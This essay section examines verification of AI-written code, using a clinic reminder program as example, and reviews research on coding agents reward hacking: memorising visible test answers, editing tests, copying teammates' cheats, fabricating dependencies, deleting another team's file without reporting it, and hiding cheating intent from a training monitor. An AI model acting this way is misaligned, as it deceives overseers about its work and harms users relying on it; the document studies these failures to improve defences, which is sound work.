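They can begin with a written plan. The clinic's plan would list situations such as a Monday appointment, a last-minute booking, a patient who cancels after the text has gone out, and the night the clocks change. Somebody who knows how the clinic works should help write the plan before looking at the code.

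The checkers should be as independent of the author as is practical. A separate program, like a chip team's reference model, could go through the clinic's diary slowly and work out who should get a text each day. Having a different company's model write that program would help, and having the receptionist work out the right answers for 20 awkward cases would help more.

The team can also set coverage goals for the situations in the plan. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* recommends measuring coverage separately from correctness, and not relying on the AI model's own account of either. For example, a test in which a patient moves an appointment counts towards coverage even if the patient then gets a text with the old time.

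Setting aside time for verification matters more when code is quick to write. Chip projects spend about half their time on verification, but a software team shouldn't simply copy that share. If a team used to spend a week writing a feature and a week checking it, and an agent now writes it in an hour, an even split would leave one hour for checking. The feature is no simpler than before, so the team should base its verification time on how much could go wrong, not on how long the code took to write.

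Finally, somebody has to decide explicitly whether the software is ready, using criteria the team agreed on before seeing the results, as Intel did for the Pentium 4. The clinic might require that its tests cover every situation in the plan, that the team has explained every failure, and that a named person has tried to read other patients' appointments. When agents make thousands of changes a day, people can't consider each one, so they have to approve the rules for which changes can go ahead without them.

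## What happens when an AI works to pass the tests?

Coding agents usually run the tests, see which ones fail, and revise the program until they all pass. This process is a large part of what makes them useful, but it also makes passing the tests weaker evidence that the program works.

### Why visible tests lose value

Suppose an agent's reminder program for the clinic is wrong for 10% of appointments. If the clinic runs 20 random tests that the agent has never seen, the program has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of passing them all, so it will probably fail at least one. Now suppose the agent sees the results and can submit up to 20 versions, each wrong for a different random 10% of appointments. The chance that at least one version passes all 20 tests is 1 − (1 − 0.12)^20, or about 92%. If the agent stops at the first version that passes, it has done nothing dishonest, but that version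 is still wrong for 10% of appointments.

Real agents change a program in response to the tests it fails, not at random. They may fix the underlying fault, or they may take a shortcut like the `return true` that StrongDM's agents wrote. The rule of three doesn't apply in either case, because it assumes that nobody adjusted the program to fit those tests. Evolution fitted Thompson's circuit to the temperature of his laboratory in much the same way.

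Held-out tests are tests that the program's author, human or AI, never sees. If a program passes 100% of the visible tests and 70% of the held-out ones, the 30-point gap suggests that the visible tests overstate the program's quality. But if a team tells an AI agent about every held-out failure and asks for a new version, the agent will soon be working to pass those tests too.

AI researchers use the term reward hacking when a model scores well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure.

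### Thirty programs with two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared results on visible and held-out tests across 30 programming tasks. The smallest was a parser for JSON, a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines. The largest was an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent received a specification, some starter code and the visible tests.

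Each visible test covered a single feature, while the held-out tests combined features. For the clinic's program, visible tests might check separately that a patient can move an appointment, cancel one, and choose to get texts in Spanish. A held-out test might have a patient who gets texts in Spanish move an appointment and then cancel it. The agents' specification included a warning that users would combine features, so the held-out tests added no new requirements. The reference solutions passed both sets of tests.

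The researchers ran about 2,000 trials with three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last of which used models from several companies. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. When the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

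Zhao and colleagues also found that the 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points (28 in their abstract) for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. But R² was only 0.21, so length accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Some short programs have features that interact awkwardly, and some long ones divide easily into parts. A few of the held-out test sets are also small. The set for an SQL database has only 11 tests, so each counts for about 9 points.

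Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably narrow the gaps. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with each of the three methods tested for managing repeated attempts. In several settings, the worst gaps grew as the agents kept working.

An earlier version of the study found the same pattern when agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The agents could see how fast each program ran alone, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole AI model. The success rate on the visible measure was 26 points higher than on the real one after 10 steps, and 58 points higher after 100 steps.

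### Cheating or unfinished work?

In the most blatant case in SpecBench, Codex had to write a C compiler and produced a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the attempts selected the fake because it had the higher score on the visible tests.

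Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that did not work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because the code for grouping results could not find columns that came from joining two tables. A hurried human programmer could easily make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues still count it as reward hacking, though they agree it was not deliberate.

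That seems too broad, because an unfinished program written in good faith will usually have a gap too. Features are harder to combine than to write one at a time. A program that doesn't work at all has no gap, because it fails both sets of tests.

Another of the researchers' results supports the same conclusion. They tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, with a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs to check its work. Nobody had developed the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so it could not have been written to game them. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them, an error the 900-program suite did not check for. About half of SpecBench's held-out tests for this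 task came from that same suite, so the compiler's held-out score may be inflated. The median gap for agents working alone on this task was 55 points.

Cheating and unfinished work require different remedies, though the difference may not matter to a customer with a broken database. More thorough visible tests can help an agent that has overlooked something, but an agent willing to store answers can store the answers to the new tests too.

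### Tests that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating more directly by giving agents tests that contradicted the specification. For example, the specification might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions.

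OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks that involved changing existing software, but only 2.9% of those that were short, self-contained problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that behaved differently when it was being tested.

How often the models cheated depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On another set of short problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a looser instruction to 1% with the strictest one. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest instruction. The loosest instruction told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so "cheating" is a harsh word for some of what they did.

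### Cheating rates in newer models

Some newer models cheat much less often. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

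| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than passing tests dishonestly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The cheating rates are useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but they don't show how often a model would cheat in a particular company's work.

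Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do, because a model that appears to have completed a difficult task may only have found a way around it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

### Agents that copy each other's cheats

Agents often work in teams and read one another's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads through that code. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to pass that test. Many of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which broke the rule 7% of the time when working alone.

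Even with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Of the agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission and can learn a method from any cheat, even a rejected one. Every honest program had failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed.

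Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new conversation may be an easy precaution.

Warnings from honest agents helped too. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a single cheater, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, a warning was much less effective, and 82% still cheated.

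Cheating may spread much less in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a faulty test. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study was more likely to cheat after seeing one. Gray Swan, by contrast, found less cheating in OpenAI's best model than in Anthropic's. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an earlier OpenAI model. A company should probably test models on its own kind of work before choosing one.

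### When the tests are wrong

Faulty tests are also common outside such experiments. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by Alibaba's AI developers, distinguishes tests that pass wrong code from tests that fail correct code. Both do extra damage when developers train a model on the results, because the model learns to repeat wrong code or avoid correct code. Some of the faulty tests the team found checked something unrelated to the task, and others required the program's output to contain a typo.

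OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, were broken. Some tests required details missing from the task description, so they rejected correct programs. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the roughly 70% that weren't broken, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They could have done this without cheating, because an honest attempt can easily pass a test that checks very little.

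Even a sound test may leave out things that matter to the people who work with the code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had 296 AI-written changes reviewed by four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

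That figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who had written them, and approved only 68%. METR therefore counts a 34% approval rate as half the human level. After this adjustment, the models' approval rate was on average 24 points lower than their test score.

Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written. The agents also had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, which a human programmer normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. An earlier METR comparison used only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

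### Hiding and protecting the tests

Hiding tests from an agent stops it from fitting its program to them. But the SWE-bench tests that METR used are normally hidden, so hiding tests does not ensure that code is good enough to accept. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the success rate of cheating fell almost to zero, as expected, since an agent could not know which wrong answer a test required. The agents also did worse on ordinary tasks, probably because they lost useful feedback. A team can keep some tests visible and hold others back, as StrongDM does with its scenarios.

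In ImpossibleBench, letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved performance on ordinary tasks. It reduced cheating particularly well with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing special code for the tested cases.

The evidence for having another party write the tests is less direct. The agents in SpecBench did not write the tests but still fitted their programs to them, so independent tests also need to be hidden from the agents.

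Making the visible tests more thorough had mixed results in SpecBench. When visible tests that combined features were added, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, a difference of about three held-out tests. The gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, perhaps because the agents could not do what the new tests required.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

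Agents cheat less if they have an acceptable way to give up. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, which reduced GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, found something similar with agents that set up software for others to run. The software needed a component that the agents had no legitimate way to get. In one existing system, the agents made a fake component in all 16 runs. With a rule against this, they still did so in 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler system that Matter built, agents given a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem made no fakes in 16 runs with two models. That is encouraging, but with so few runs the true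 rate could still be as high as 17%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Existing systems needed further changes before the method worked.

A rule may also fail to prevent a shortcut its author didn't foresee. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) studies this by building shortcuts into tasks in a way that lets software detect their use, then varying how much the instructions reveal about them.

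### Catching cheats after the fact and during training

AI models can also check a record of an agent's actions for cheating. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86 to 89% of the cheats on short problems, but only 42 to 65% on changes to existing software. Reviews by a second model, like paddo's, may therefore miss many cheats in the work where teams most need such reviews.

Asking an agent to check itself for cheating is even less dependable. In the earlier version of the SpecBench study, self-checking reduced reward hacking on the graphics-chip programs from 78.5% to about 60% in the best settings. But on a second set of tasks, one of those settings raised reward hacking from 44% to 65%.

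Better training has produced some of the largest measured improvements. The Qwen Team first removed the easiest ways to cheat, for example by deleting later changes from a project's history, which might contain the answer. After that, most shortcuts were no longer associated with success. Agents that tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% overall, though they may have tampered mainly on harder tasks. Agents that found an existing solution still passed 72% of the time.

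The team then added a monitor to the training of one of its models. The monitor examined the model's commands, the files it opened and the websites it visited, and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. On average across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using a suspicious shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone who looked only at that figure might have concluded that the monitor had made the model worse.

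The team used the monitor both to produce the improvement and to measure it, so the figures leave out any shortcut that the monitor didn't detect. To find new shortcuts, the team had another AI agent inspect samples of recent attempts, and added what it found to the monitor's list. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide its cheating. In research that Vaid cites, developers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The Qwen Team's monitor checks actions, which are harder to hide than intentions, but a model could still learn to cheat in ways that are not on the list.

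## What is lost when nobody understands the code?

Even sound, thorough tests check only what a program does now. Its owners will also have to repair and change it, sometimes in a hurry. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in the 1980s that people can do this well only if they understand why the program is the way it is, and that the code and its documentation cannot fully convey that understanding.

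### Naur's two cases

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a team that had written a good compiler and a second team that wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. The first team supplied annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. The second team was highly motivated, but several of its main proposals ignored features that the documents discussed at length, and added patches that would have ruined the design. The first team spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first team's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it ineffective.

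Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years and relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code. Programmers at individual installations had the documents and the producer's guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

Naur says that the experienced programmers had a "theory" of the program, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. They could explain how each part of the program related to the activity it supported, justify how it was written, and see how best to fit in a new demand. To see how to fit in a new demand, a programmer has to recognise that it resembles something the program already does. Naur thought people could not reduce such resemblances to written rules, just as they could not do so for resemblances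 between faces or the tastes of wines.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep producing useful results, and people notice it is dead only when they want a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone. He thought a new team should usually discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

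This is an argument from experience, and two cases can't prove that anything is impossible. The second team overlooked relevant features that its documents covered, which may show only that long documents are hard to use. Naur's advice to start again is easier to follow now that agents can write the replacement, but if nobody reads the replacement either, the team still has no theory of it.

### Lines, architecture and purpose

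Understanding a program can mean understanding every line, the architecture (how the parts fit together), or the purpose (what the program is for and why it behaves as it does). In the clinic's program, one line might compare two dates. The architecture includes the diary, the part that decides whom to text, and the part that sends the texts. One purpose of the reminders is to let patients cancel while staff are there to offer the appointment to someone else. The receptionist can understand that purpose without seeing any code.

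Naur's argument is mostly about understanding a program's architecture and purpose. If he is right, some tasks should become harder without that understanding. Someone diagnosing a failure that the tests didn't cover has to work out which parts could have caused it, and someone changing the design has to know what depends on it. Anyone judging whether the tests are the right ones needs to know what the program is for, or they may approve a test that wrongly requires reminders on a Sunday.

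The fourth task is responding to an attack. If a stranger is copying the clinic's diary by changing the numbers in its links, the team must quickly decide what to turn off. It helps if they already know what else uses those numbers and whether patients could still cancel without the links.

### A missed appointment with every test passing

Suppose the clinic's program checks the diary every ten minutes so that it can text reminders to patients who book late. To avoid sending the same reminder twice, it keeps a list of the patient and appointment date for each one it has sent.

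A patient has a blood test at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a doctor's appointment at 3 p.m. The program texts her about the blood test and adds her to the list of patients reminded for Tuesday. When it reaches the 3 p.m. appointment, it finds her on the list and sends nothing, and she misses the appointment. The program passes every test because none includes a patient with two appointments on one day. A receptionist who looks into her complaint would find her on the list and might conclude that the program worked.

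*How to Debug AI-Generated Code (and Code You Didn't Write)* (Zilberfeld, 2026) advises programmers to confirm a bug, write a test that fails because of it, and then look for the cause. Here the new test gives a patient two appointments on one day and checks that the patient gets two texts. An agent quickly finds the cause and changes the list to record appointment numbers instead of patients and dates. The new test and all the old ones pass.

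The following week, a patient gets a text about his Wednesday appointment, then moves it to Friday. The appointment keeps its number, which is already on the list, so the program doesn't text him about Friday. The old list would have allowed a second text because the date had changed. Recording the number with the date and time would have fixed the first fault without causing the second.

Someone who knew why the list used dates would probably have foreseen the mistake. A short comment in the code or a test with a moved appointment could also have prevented it, so the missing knowledge was easy to write down here. A harder problem is that an agent may have chosen dates without anyone thinking about moved appointments. Then there was never a reason for anyone to remember, and the program handled those appointments correctly by luck.

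### Nobody understood all of it before, either

Large systems became too big for any one person to understand long before AI. Naur mentions a commercial system with 500 programmers, and he expected teams, not individuals, to hold a program's theory. Some code is also still in use after everyone who understood it has gone. *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo’s CTO isn’t worried* (Deslandes, 2026) describes how the debugging company Undo makes its money from costly bugs in such code, some of it written 30 years ago by engineers nobody can find.

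But somebody usually understood each part of those systems when they wrote it. If nobody reads the code an agent writes, no person may ever have understood some parts of it.

Defenders of unread code can reply that agents will explain it whenever anyone asks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases*, Claude Code explores code much as an engineer would, by opening files, searching for text and following references between files. O'Reilly reports that Cat Wu of the Claude Code team advises junior engineers to start by asking the agent all their "dumb questions" about the codebase.

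Agents can sometimes also recover the reasons behind a design. In Spatie's *Reading code with AI, not generating it*, a developer describes giving Claude the code and database design of an unfamiliar project. The developer found the database's history useful as well as its structure, because clients change their minds and programmers then extend, split or partly abandon the tables. Naur thought documents leave out much of this kind of knowledge. But the second compiler team may not have read every document and old version of the code, as an agent can, so Naur's case doesn't show that an agent would make the same mistakes.

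But an agent can only find reasons that left some trace. If nobody recorded why the list used dates and someone at the clinic asks, the agent may invent a plausible reason. The Trail of Bits engineer whose copying detector crashed had also received a plausible but wrong explanation from Claude.

### The Claude Code team's claim

The Claude Code team relies most on explanations like these. Wang says code review is meant both to find problems before release and to spread knowledge of the codebase across the team. If people read less code, they need another way to spread that knowledge.

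According to *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), the Claude Code team acknowledges that none of its members has a complete mental model of the tool, and adds that "we don't think anyone needs to". The pseudonymous commentator takes this to mean that engineers can ask Claude to explain any part when they need it.

Taken literally, the claim is modest, because even with 500 programmers nobody had a complete mental model of the system. Engineers could give up on a complete model and still understand the architecture and purpose. But claudenews objects that the team is claiming much more than that it can usually get by without such a model. If Claude both writes the code and explains it, the team needs a way to notice when Claude is confidently wrong. claudenews cites an example from the team's own account in which a model gave a neat answer that was wrong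 in a way that mattered to users.

A few weeks earlier, Ewerlöf (2026), an engineer who has built his own AI coding tools, had attacked the broader idea of leaving code unread. In *Coding is NOT solved*, he writes, "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." He makes exceptions for personal software, prototypes, throwaway programs whose results are easy to check, and cyberweapons. For everything else, he thinks the effort people put into understanding code should depend on how many users a failure could hurt, whether the failure could spread, and how soon anyone would notice it.

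Scaling the effort to the risk makes sense, and the Claude Code team does something similar when it decides who must approve a change. Ewerlöf's rule about responsibility seems too strict, since a chip company takes responsibility for an Arm processor core that its engineers may never have read. But the chip company can call Arm's engineers when something goes wrong, while a company with unread AI-written code may have only another agent to ask.

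### What people know about code they have just written

Several experiments have measured how well people understand code they produced with AI. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers each write one short Java program by hand and another with an AI chatbot. All of these programs passed the researchers' tests. For a third task, participants read only the description. The researchers then planted faults in each participant's two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

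| Code | Planted faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Using the chatbot cut the average writing time from almost 25 minutes to under 15. Searching the code for faults took only half a minute longer, but people missed about one more fault in every twelve. Those who copied most from the chatbot did worst. One participant admitted to submitting code as soon as the tests passed and called it "a problem for my future self".

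A team that never reads its agents' code is closer to the third row. Its engineers would start with no memory of the code, and real systems are far larger than one short method. But participants still found two thirds of the faults in unfamiliar code, in about four minutes on average. Some of the advantage of handwritten code came from memory, since participants said they had remembered the original for 59% of the faults they found in it. That part of the advantage would presumably fade over the following months.

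*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a larger gap in memory. Students with AI help scored 89% on a programming task, compared with 69% for those without it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the other group. This is weak evidence of practical loss, because a programmer can look up a line.

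In a small, preliminary comparison, *VibeJam* (2026) found that people who had built websites with coding agents had a good idea of what their sites did but knew little about the code. They answered 87.5% of questions about their site's features correctly, and 62.5% of those about which functions its code contained. Guessing would have scored 50% on average.

### Changing the code without the agent

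*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying maintenance. The researchers had 54 computer science students build a web game, a tic-tac-toe variant with a 5 × 5 board. One group used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other group used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers assigned the tools at random and did not warn the students about what came next.

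The students first answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from snippets in some of the questions. They then had 20 minutes, with only the chatbot to help, to add a new way to win, colour the symbols and add a reset button. The students who had used the agent had built better games in less time, but they understood their code much less. They did not do much better than the others at extending it, even though they started with better code.

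When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at the extension. This fits the idea that poor understanding cancelled out the benefit of better code. But the tool also affected how good the first version was, so this comparison is less reliable than the randomized one. The agent's users also did not do clearly worse on questions about how changing a piece of code would affect the website, which may be the knowledge a maintainer needs most.

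Smaller studies that Oertel and colleagues summarise had milder results. In one, 15 people worked on an existing codebase, and an AI assistant improved their performance without improving their understanding. Those who often checked its work tended to understand more. Another study, with 21 people, found no major difference in understanding with and without AI.

These experiments mostly concern individual lines, functions and small programs. Architecture has been studied much less, though Oertel and colleagues mention a 16-person study in which a diagram of agent-written code shifted participants' attention towards how its parts were related. None of these studies had people use an agent to repair a large system in service after months of changes that nobody had read. They therefore don't settle the dispute over Claude Code, whose engineers can ask for an explanation at any time.

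### Learning less while getting the work done

A person can also finish a task with AI without learning the skills needed to check the next one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 developers into two equal groups. More than half had at least seven years' experience, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. One group could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete answers. Both groups then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

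The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, about 15% of the total. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

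The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four developers who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who generated code and then asked questions about it scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the developers chose their own approach, the better scorers may have been more curious to begin with.

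The study measured how well people learned a library in one sitting, not whether they understood a codebase they maintained. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that controlled experiments can measure learning, but not at the scale of current AI use, and that large-scale data on everyday use doesn't show what people learn.

### Is debugging getting harder?

InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents have sped up the writing of code but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried out the survey for Undo, which sells tools that record a running program so that engineers can replay a failure, and so benefits if companies worry about debugging. In *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering*, Law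 (2026) also argues on Undo's behalf that engineers struggle to understand and fix code that AI writes in minutes.

Debugging can become the bottleneck without getting any harder. If a feature used to take ten hours to write and five to debug, and an agent now writes it in one hour, the same five hours of debugging take up most of the time. To show that lost understanding caused the bottleneck, researchers would need to find that similar bugs take longer to fix than before.

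In *AI code causes real world production outages*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI-written code. Code written by people causes outages too, and without a rate for each kind of code, the figure can't show which is less reliable or takes longer to repair.

Wang recognises that saving time on review doesn't help a team if it spends that time fixing what bad code breaks. The Claude Code team tracks reverts, incidents, how often people have to approve or comment on a change, and how long changes wait for a person to do so. The time engineers take to diagnose an unexpected failure would measure lost understanding more directly. Companies that keep incident records could compare these times for code that someone had read and code that nobody had read. The failures would have to be similarly difficult, because people tend to read the riskiest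 code, which may take longer to repair anyway.

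## Who bears the cost of checking, and who answers for failures?

Coding agents have made software cheap to write, but somebody still has to pay to check it, repair it and compensate anyone it harms. A company usually pays for its own checks, while customers and strangers may bear much of the loss when those checks miss a fault, so checking too little can be profitable. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this problem will grow, because AI lowers the cost of producing work faster than the cost of checking it.

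### When does checking pay?

Suppose a company sells the appointment-reminder program to clinics. An agent writes a change that is worth $1,000 to the company and costs $50 to produce. The change has a 5% chance of containing a fault that lets strangers read patients' appointments. The fault would cost the company $2,000 in repairs and lost sales, and would cost patients and clinics $18,000. An engineer can check the change for $200, which would reduce the chance of a fault to 1%.

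The check lowers the chance of a fault by four percentage points, which saves the company $80 on average. That is less than the check costs, so the company makes more money by skipping it. But when everyone's losses are counted, the check saves an average of $800.

Without the check, the company makes $850 on average and others lose $900, so the change does more harm than good. With the check, the company makes $730 and others lose $180, for a net gain of $550. A manager may understand all of this and still skip the check.

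A $200 check isn't worth running on every change. If the worst possible fault is a crooked button that would cost everyone a total of $500, the check saves only $20 on average. If the fault would make the company undercharge its customers by $10,000, the check saves the company $400 on average, so the company has reason to run it without outside pressure.

Liability can make the company check for the privacy fault too. The check is worthwhile if a fault would cost the company more than $5,000. The company already stands to lose $2,000, so it will check if it also expects to pay more than $3,000 in compensation, a sixth of what others lose. Its decision depends on the compensation it expects to pay, which may be less than the victims are entitled to. If they are entitled to full compensation but only one in ten claims it, the company expects to pay $1,800 and still skips the check.

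### Two costs and four zones

Catalini and colleagues describe the whole economy in similar terms. Their cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as computers improve. Their cost to verify a task is:

cost to verify = wage × delay ÷ experience

The time before anyone can tell whether work was right ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment. Experienced people can judge sooner, but they cost more. If a checker with twice the experience takes half the time but earns three times the wage, checking costs 50% more.

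A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than a person. It has the work checked only if checking costs no more than its checking budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. In the privacy example, the budget is $80, and making the firm liable for a sixth of others' losses raises it to $200. The decisions whether to automate and whether to check divide work into four zones. The percentages in the table are invented.

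| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone (40% of tasks) | Runaway risk zone (30%) |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone (10%) | Pure tacit zone (20%) |

In this example, agents can cheaply do 70% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, 20 percentage points, the measurability gap. They acknowledge that the gap doesn't quite measure the danger, which comes from the 30% of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They expect computing power to keep adding tasks to that group, while checking depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all.

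The formula for the cost to verify seems to overstate the cost of some checks. A fault that exposes patients' appointments could go unnoticed for years, but an engineer can test for it in ten minutes by changing the number in a link. Catalini and colleagues would presumably say that such a test shortens the delay. They also justify the formula by pointing out that a checker may be responsible for the outcome until the truth emerges, even if the check took an hour.

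The paper's treatment of unchecked work is harder to defend. Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work, people can check 60% of it, and 90% of the work does what people intended. In the model, the 600 checked units count as output. Of the 400 unchecked units, 40 look useful but do harm, which the paper calls a "Trojan Horse" externality. The other 360 do what people intended but add nothing to output. But an unchecked reminder program that happens to work still reminds patients. The model therefore understates what firms and their customers gain from unchecked work, and so understates how tempted firms are to release it.

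### Checks that benefit other people

A company that checks its work also helps others, for example by publishing a testing tool or discovering a kind of fault that other companies then know to look for. Catalini and colleagues argue that a company will check too little because it pays the full cost and receives only part of the benefit.

The reverse also happens, when one author saves time by leaving work to many users. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that this happens with scientific papers, because an author structures an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. The same goes for software libraries. If an author saves ten hours by publishing a library without good tests, and 1,000 companies each spend an hour checking it, together they spend 1,000 hours. Companies that don't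 check it take on the risk instead.

According to MIT Sloan, where he works, Catalini thinks competitive pressure will lead firms to ignore calls to use AI only to assist people. He recommends building checks into how companies use AI, with tools that monitor its output and bring people back in when necessary.

### Where will experienced checkers come from?

People usually learn to check work by doing it. Catalini and colleagues worry that if agents take over the routine tasks of junior staff, few people will gain the experience to become senior checkers. They call this the missing junior loop.

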